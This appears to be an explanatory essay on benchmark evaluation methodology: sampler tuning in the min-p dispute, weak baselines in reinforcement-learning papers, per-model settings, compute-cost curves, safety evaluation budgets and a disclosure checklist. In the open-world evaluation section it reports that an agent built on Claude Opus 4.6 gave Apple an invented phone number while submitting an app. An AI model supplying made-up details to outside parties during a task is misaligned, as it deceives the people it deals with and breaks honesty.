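Researchers have argued over these problems in evaluations of min-p, a rule for discarding unlikely tokens. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p outperforms top-p and other samplers across benchmarks and temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and found that the samplers perform about the same when tuned equally. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) says the work began after a fellow student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to feel that he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to present.

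The original paper's GSM8K scores for Llama 3.1 8B show where the two sides differ. The table reports scores at a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.05.

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| 0.7 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| 1.0 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

Min-p scores 85.1% and top-p 84.9% when each is run at its best temperature. Min-p is far better at a temperature of 1.5 or 2.0, but those are poor choices for this benchmark because every sampler does much better at lower temperatures.

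Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger sweep on GSM8K. They tested nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, each before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions, for 18 versions in all. They compared min-p, top-p, top-k and basic sampling, which has no truncation, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3.0. At each temperature, they tried six thresholds for each of the three truncating samplers, giving each of those samplers 186 settings. They ran every setting three times.

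To make the comparison fair, they drew the same number of settings, from 1 to 100, at random for each sampler and recorded the best score. They repeated this 150 times and averaged the results. The best scores are still somewhat too high, but every sampler has the same number of chances to score well by luck. The choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions, and top-p did better for the other three.

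Nguyen and colleagues objected that the sweep used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had copied the format from the Nguyen team's public notebook, which that team then corrected. A second sweep with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher on two Gemma 2 models. The two sweeps together took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

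In their revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users often pick a temperature first. The comparison is a reasonable way to choose a sampler for someone who wants varied stories and has already settled on a high temperature. It doesn't show whether min-p can raise a benchmark score, because an evaluator who tunes the settings can also lower the temperature. The paper also compares 20 combinations of settings for each sampler, using majority votes on GSM8K. Min-p gave better trade-offs between accuracy and the variety of correct answers, so it may still help people who value variety for its own sake.

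The paper's results for Mistral 7B show how the best of many scores can mislead. The highest GSM8K score, 44.1%, comes from a search over unusually strict min-p thresholds. That search produced 15 scores at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, with an average of 41.7%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the best of 15 equally good settings could score about 2.4 points above their average by chance, which matches the actual gap.

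### Unequal tuning in the min-p tests

In a test of creative writing, GPT-4 Turbo compared each sampler's responses with those from basic sampling at temperature 1.0. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p got about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling, which gave it more chances to score well by luck. Its best setting won 56.5% of comparisons, but a second run of that setting with a different random seed, included in the revised paper's full results, won only 52.9%. The 95% margin of error is 3.7 points, so the second run alone doesn't show that the setting beats basic sampling.

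The choice of which scores to report also favoured min-p. At temperature 1.0, the original table listed 52.0% for min-p and 50.1% for top-p. Other thresholds had given 50.1% for min-p and 50.4% for top-p, so the table reported min-p's higher score and top-p's lower one. Nguyen and colleagues now report 50.4% for top-p. The change is tiny compared with the margin of error, so neither version of the table supports a difference between the two methods at this temperature.

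They had also asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity, and 54 responses passed their attention checks. They pooled all the conditions in one paired test and found a significant advantage for min-p. But half the conditions used a top-p of 0.1, which allows very little randomness. At temperature 1.0, raters gave the stories written with that top-p setting 2.4 out of 10 for diversity, compared with 5.8 for min-p at a threshold of 0.2. Much of min-p's lead therefore came from a poor top-p setting.

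Schaeffer and colleagues set those conditions aside and ran 12 separate paired tests on the rest, comparing min-p with both top-p and basic sampling. Five tests favoured min-p at the 5% level, but only one did after the Bonferroni correction. They also found that the paper had left out the ratings for basic sampling, which made up a third of the data. The original authors later restored them.

Min-p may still have a small advantage, since its average rating was higher in all 12 comparisons. However, everyone rated the same three stories for each condition. If min-p happened to produce three good ones, all the raters would score it highly. Checking for this would require new stories, because additional raters would be scoring the same three.

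The researchers who introduced min-p ran a second human study with different software, because the first program had applied temperature after truncation, which weakens the effect of truncating. They report that the new study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p outscored the other methods only in conditions where its own ratings were lower than in other conditions, so someone who wanted the best stories would gain nothing from using it.

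On GSM8K, min-p mostly reduces the drop in score at high temperatures and rarely raises the best achievable score. Schaeffer and colleagues tested sampler settings on only one benchmark, and they acknowledge that more research is needed before concluding that all samplers perform equally well. Min-p may help slightly on some tasks, since Orly and colleagues measured small gains on hard Hi-ToM questions that held up in a held-out test.

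### Weak baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

Tuning one side of a comparison more than the other can also make a training method look better than it is. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers usually report the rise in score from the original model to the trained one. If they run the original with a poor prompt or a short token limit, better settings might have produced part of that rise without any training.

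Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated many such models on six maths benchmarks. They used the same software throughout, tuned the settings for each method and averaged three or ten runs, depending on the benchmark. Averaging matters because some of these benchmarks are very small. AIME'24, from a US mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, AIME'24 scores varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed the score by up to 8 points, even after averaging several runs.

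Several reported gains disappeared under these conditions. Three models called Open-RS were originally reported to improve by 10 to 15 points on benchmarks including AIME. In the new evaluation, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, while the model they were built from scored 28.7%.

Other gains were real on AIME'24 but mostly did not appear on AIME'25, a newer set of 30 problems that can serve as a held-out test. The table compares each trained model with its own starting model.

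| Trained model | Gain on AIME'24 (points) | Gain on AIME'25 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 |

Variation between random seeds can't explain LIMR's 10-point gain, because its standard error over ten runs is only about 1.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this pattern overfitting. Researchers may have kept the training choices that happened to suit AIME'24, or the models may have seen its problems before. More runs on AIME'24 would not have revealed either problem. DeepScaleR is the clearest success in the table, since it gained about as much on the new problems as on the old ones.

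Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the original models' scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the original model than its developer or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In several cases, the trained model scored below the original model's correct score. Chandak and colleagues attribute the original models' low scores to problems such as unsuitable prompt formats, poor answer parsing, temperatures other than the recommended one and different token limits.

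One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, attracted attention by reporting that even random rewards improved a model's maths. It reported a starting score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model using a simple prompt without solved examples. The table shows how much of each reported gain remains when measured from the higher baseline.

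| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain over a 64.3% baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | About 14 |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 26.5 | About 11 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 24.6 | About 9 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | About 6 |
| The right format | 16.4 | About 1 |

The right-hand column isn't a fair comparison either, because it compares the trained models' scores under the old settings with the original model's score under better ones. If better settings also raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the reported gains would be correct. Researchers would have to run the original and trained models with the same good settings to find out, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask them to release their trained models and individual answers.

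The trained models probably had less to gain from better settings, since training can itself teach a model to use the expected format. The large gain from rewarding format alone fits this explanation. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from the same original model by a different method. With tuned settings for both models, Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH-500, 15.1 points above the original. Training with correct rewards can therefore improve scores substantially, but by much less than 28.8 points.

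Unequal compute causes a similar error. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that many reports compare a trained model and a baseline with different compute budgets, so a gain from compute can be mistaken for a gain from training.

An improvement can look larger than it is when the baseline is poorly tuned and the new model's best score is partly due to chance. Suppose a training method has no effect, so the model's true score with good settings is 70% both before and after training. The researchers test the original model with a poor default prompt and measure 62%. They then try 20 settings on the trained model and report the best score, 74%. Of the apparent 12-point improvement, 8 points come from understating the original model's score and 4 from overstating the trained model's. If they tuned both models equally and scored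 them on held-out questions, the difference would be zero on average.

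## Whether evaluators should tune settings for each model and task

Evaluators can make a comparison fair by tuning every model equally, giving all models the same settings, following each provider's recommendations, or publishing scores at several budgets instead of a single number. The best policy depends mostly on what the score is for.

### One setting for every model

In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) argue for using the same temperature for every model. In their benchmark, two AI agents play a video game about defusing a bomb, where one agent sees the bomb and the other has the instructions. All five models ran at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers argue that tuning the temperature for each model would mix the effect of the configuration with the capabilities they want to measure. If one model led another by 5 points after separate tuning, part of the lead might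 come from a luckier or more thorough search for settings. A common temperature prevents this and requires no extra work.

However, a common value can favour some models. Orly and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.1 suits Qwen3-8B on programming problems but lowers GPT OSS's score by about 5 points. In early trials by Parekh and colleagues, models at 0.3 or below got stuck repeating the same unproductive thoughts and actions. They chose 0.6 because it matched advice for InternVL 3.5, the weakest of their five models. They left top-p, top-k and repetition penalties at each provider's default, so the sampling settings were not fully equal.

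The benchmark also shows how using the same setting for every model can hide ability. Parekh and colleagues switched reasoning off, or to its minimum, for all models. In early tests, models had used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about a minute while the bomb's timer was running. No model defused any of the ten main bombs in real time. The researchers then stopped the clock while the models were writing, and they describe these results as an upper bound without time pressure. But they kept reasoning off or at its minimum and still limited each response to 1,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defused 39.1% of the simplest bombs with the clock stopped, and might have defused more with reasoning on.

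Evaluators can no longer set a common temperature for some models. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which compares models from Anthropic and OpenAI on document retrieval, notes that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject sampling parameters, so the researchers could set the temperature to 0 for OpenAI's models but not for these two. They also found no equivalent reasoning settings across the two companies. They ran Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking to measure the effect of reasoning within one model, but this could not make the comparison between companies equal.

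### Recommended settings and equal tuning

Using each provider's recommended settings avoids some of these problems. The provider has probably tested the model more than anyone else, and many customers will use the settings it recommends. Yang and colleagues chose this policy to keep their own ad hoc choices from affecting the results. It also protects evaluators from the suspicion that they picked settings to favour a particular model.

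The main objection to using the developer's recommended settings is that the developer benefits from a high score. A company that tuned its recommended temperature on popular benchmarks would gain an advantage on them, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. The developer may also recommend high reasoning effort, which raises the score by using more compute.

The effect of a recommended setting can also be hard to test later. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) ran a physics test at a temperature of 0.7 and again at 1.0, which Google recommends. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and the Pro model was smaller at 1.0. But Google had deprecated Gemini 3 Pro in the meantime, so the second run used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap may have narrowed because of the new model rather than the temperature.

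Tuning every model equally is fairer in principle, because no model has to run at a value that happens to suit a competitor. It can also change results substantially. In the dispute over min-p, most of the method's apparent advantage on maths problems disappeared when every sampler got the same number of trials. But evaluators have to choose between equal trials and equal spending. Twenty trials cost much more for a model that reasons at length than for one that answers directly, so an equal budget in dollars gives the first model fewer trials. A model that rejects sampling parameters also has fewer settings to tune.

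Tuning every model equally is often too expensive as well. The real-time games in the bomb benchmark cost about $247 for Sonnet 4.6 before savings from caching. Running them at 20 settings would cost almost $5,000 for that model alone, and the evaluator would have to repeat the search for each new model. With only ten main bombs, the search would also be very prone to selection bias.

Epoch AI warns that customizing an agent's scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", which means adjusting the software until the score on that benchmark goes up. It suggests two kinds of test. A standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough to compare models, but evaluators who want to find out what the best systems can do should use leading products such as Claude Code. Tests of these products are harder to reproduce, partly because companies keep updating them.

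On software repair, the two kinds of test may give similar results. In the three-scaffold experiment described earlier, Liu and Han found no consistent advantage for full products over mini-SWE-agent. The distinction probably matters more on tasks such as web browsing, where the tools a scaffold provides can have a large effect.

### The case for curves

Noam Brown, who researches reasoning models at OpenAI, thinks the more serious problem is that scores are published without the compute budget. In his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, he argued that single scores obscure trends in capability and safety because performance increasingly depends on how much compute a model uses to answer. He proposes plotting performance against compute instead.

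Brown's main example is GPT-5.5. In an interview for No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said people were sceptical of the model at first because it beat GPT-5.4 by only a few points on some published benchmarks. But at maximum settings, GPT-5.4 uses much more thinking time than GPT-5.5. Brown says GPT-5.5 is a substantial improvement when both models get the same thinking time.

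Suppose an older model scores 70% using 100,000 tokens per question, and a newer one scores 73% using 30,000. A table of their best scores shows a gain of 3 points. But if the older model scores only 61% with 30,000 tokens, the gain at equal compute is 12 points.

Brown argues that letting both models run until their scores stop rising would take too long on some benchmarks, because current models with a reasonable scaffold can keep improving for weeks. Evaluators should therefore either fix a budget in tokens, money or time, or publish the whole curve of score against budget.

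Brown works for the company that makes both models, and he gave no measurements for this comparison in the interview. The result also depends on whether the models are compared by tokens or by dollars. According to *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions*, OpenAI raised the price per token for GPT-5.5 but said that the model's lower token use more than made up for it. Any advantage over GPT-5.4 is therefore smaller in dollars than in tokens.

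Other evidence suggests that many curves flatten. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns and a plateau for models from every release period in its data. The two positions are compatible if the plateau comes early on some tasks and very late on others. The UK AI Security Institute's results for medical conversations and terminal tasks fit this pattern. A single score leaves out very little where the curve is flat.

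Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, had already argued that evaluators should control for cost. They re-ran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval and compared them with simple alternatives. One of these, called "warming", has the model write a new program whenever the last one fails the example tests, up to five times, while gradually raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the three cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

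Without the simple alternatives for comparison, a reader might have credited the agents' planning and debugging for accuracy that came from more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to control for cost even when the expense doesn't matter. Brown makes a similar point about running a model five times and submitting the best answer, which looks like a better system but may show no improvement over the original model given the same compute.

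ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* already plots scores against cost per task. It connects each model's results at different reasoning levels with a line and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

A curve of scores across compute budgets still depends on the prompt, the temperature and the scaffold. If these settings suit a model poorly, the curve will understate what that model can do at every budget. Publishing curves solves the problem of unequal compute, but evaluators still have to decide how to choose the other settings.

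### How to compare two curves

In July 2026 METR published a review of ways to turn a curve of score against expenditure into a metric. Expenditure can mean money, tokens or time. Four of the metrics need no comparison with human performance:

- **Score at fixed expenditure** is the score at a chosen budget. Most benchmarks report this, and it works well if the curve flattens before the budget runs out.
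- **Score at the practical plateau** is the score at the point where extra spending adds less than some chosen amount. It has no value if the curve never flattens.
- **Expenditure at fixed score** is the least a model must spend to reach a target score. It is infinite if the model can't reach the target.
- **Returns to expenditure** is the rate at which extra spending raises the score, for example in points per tenfold increase.

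These metrics can rank two models differently when the models' curves cross. MIRI found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. If that were true of every pair of models and every way of measuring the budget, any shared budget would give the same ranking. But larger models usually cost more per token, so curves that don't cross when plotted against tokens can still cross when plotted against dollars.

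The table shows the share of tasks that two invented models solve at a given cost per task. Model A is cheap and levels off early, while Model B needs more spending but eventually solves a larger share.

| Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 20% |
| $1 | 55% | 40% |
| $10 | 60% | 60% |
| $100 | 61% | 80% |
| $1,000 | 61% | 82% |

The curves cross at $10. If the evaluator stops when a tenfold increase in spending adds less than 5 points, Model A reaches its plateau at $10 and Model B at $100.

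| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 | 55% | 40% | A |
| Score at $100 | 61% | 80% | B |
| Score at the plateau | 60% | 80% | B |
| Cost of reaching 40% | $0.10 | $1 | A |
| Cost of reaching 80% | Not reached | $100 | B |
| Gain from $1 to $10 | 5 points | 20 points | B |

Even a single metric can favour either model, depending on the budget or target the evaluator chooses. Model A would look clearly better if the evaluator published only the scores at $1, and B would if they published only the scores at $100.

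METR also describes a metric that weighs the score against its cost. Suppose a solved task is worth $20 to a customer. Model A does best at $1 per task, where it solves 55% of tasks and earns $11 per task on average, for a net value of $10. Model B also does best at $1, but its net value is only $7. If a solved task is worth $1,000, the best choice is Model B at $100 per task, with a net value of $700, compared with at most $590 for Model A.

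An evaluator can save money when measuring the curves by running a model once with a large budget and recording its score along the way. However, the early scores may understate what the agent would do if it had a small budget from the start, because an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. METR suggests telling agents their budget and how the evaluator will score them. It also recommends counting all costs, including those of any experiments an agent runs.

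### Buyers, researchers and safety evaluators

A company that wants the best performance at a given price should usually tune the settings for its own task, because it can spread the one-time cost of the search over many requests. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA by searching for prompts and examples that were accurate and short. The prompts they found cost 53% less to run on GPT-3.5 and 41% less on Llama-3-70B than standard optimized prompts, with similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. A company with millions of requests should almost certainly run such a search, but one with a few hundred might not recover the cost.

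Buyers also need actual prices. One hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. The two models seemed to cost about the same on a 2024 chart by Mixtral's developer, Mistral, which compared models by the number of parameters they use for each token.

A researcher comparing two training methods, by contrast, needs to give both models the same questions, marking rule and inference compute. Kapoor and colleagues advise against using dollars for this kind of comparison, because prices fall over time and depend on a company's size. Using the same prompt and temperature for both models is a reasonable start, but a careful researcher would also compare them after tuning each model's settings equally. If one training method wins in both comparisons, its advantage probably doesn't depend on the settings. If it wins only with the shared settings, those settings may suit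 it better.

A safety evaluator wants to know the most someone could get a model to do, so tuning for each task is appropriate. Selection bias matters less when the evaluator only needs to know whether something is possible. If one of fifty configurations produces a working cyberattack, the model can produce it, even if that run was lucky. The bias does matter if the evaluator reports how often the attack works.

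The budget matters even more for these tests. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) said that companies typically spend less than $100 on evaluations for catastrophic risks, while a state could easily spend $10 million. AI companies have safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities require extra safeguards, but Brown said that most of these frameworks don't specify the budget at which to measure those capabilities.

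Brown wants the frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use, and evaluators to project results beyond the budgets they can test. Expensive tests can also give early warning, because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. He acknowledges that researchers have done little work on such projections. Evaluators can be sure of the result on a month-long task only by running the model for the full month.

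AISI has started to work this way, testing models at several budgets and developing methods to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. About 8% of the tasks in its short cybersecurity set were solved only at budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI is also revising its safety framework. OpenAI announced the change after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, so the revision isn't evidence that it has accepted Brown's proposals.

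Better settings and larger budgets cannot correct every error in a benchmark. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain why scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because test questions leak into training data. Benchmarks also leave out many of the complications of real work. Scores can be too low because budgets are small, or because a website's bot check stops an agent that could otherwise have finished. A model's score could therefore be lower than the best settings would allow and still exaggerate how useful the model is at work.

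They recommend supplementing benchmarks with a few long, real-world tasks in which people can help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first experiment, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 developed a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The experiment cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it.

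The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number, which a pass-or-fail score would not have recorded. One success shows that the task is possible, but not how often the agent would succeed. The researchers accept that such tests cannot rank models reliably, because results may vary more between runs than between agents.

A public leaderboard has to serve all these readers. Tuning the sampling settings for each benchmark would add a lot to the cost of evaluation and usually raise scores by only a point or two. A leaderboard would probably be more useful if it instead used recommended sampling settings and a common prompt that allows reasoning, and reported results at several effort levels. Buyers could then find the score at the price they plan to pay, and safety evaluators could see whether more compute was still improving results.

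### What a published score should disclose

Evaluators have no settled standard for reporting their settings. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, built on that draft with advice for independent evaluators, including how to bring out a model's full capability.

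The problems described so far suggest that a published score should come with at least the following:

1. The exact model version, the company hosting it and the date of the run.
2. The benchmark version, the number of questions, the marking rule and the treatment of errors and tasks that did not run.
3. The full prompt and, for agents, the scaffold, its version and its tools.
4. The temperature and other sampling settings, including any that the service rejected or ignored.
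5. The reasoning effort, all limits on tokens, turns or time, and the share of runs that reached a limit.
6. The number of attempts and submissions, any feedback the model received, and the rule for choosing an answer. The evaluator should say whether that rule relies on the answer key.
7. How the evaluator chose the settings. If there was a search, the report should give the number of settings tried, the questions used and whether the final score comes from a held-out split.
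8. The average number of tokens and the cost per question, including discarded attempts, with scores at two or more budgets if the score is still rising.
9. The number of repeated runs and the standard error.

Much of this fits in a few sentences, for example: "The model scored 71% on 1,000 held-out questions, with one attempt each and a standard error of 1.4 points. We used the provider's recommended temperature of 1.0, high reasoning effort and a limit of 64,000 tokens, which 2% of runs reached. We tried four prompts on 200 other questions and kept the best. The average cost was $0.12 per question. At medium effort, the model scored 66% at an average cost of $0.05 per question." The prompt, software versions and individual answers can go in a public file.
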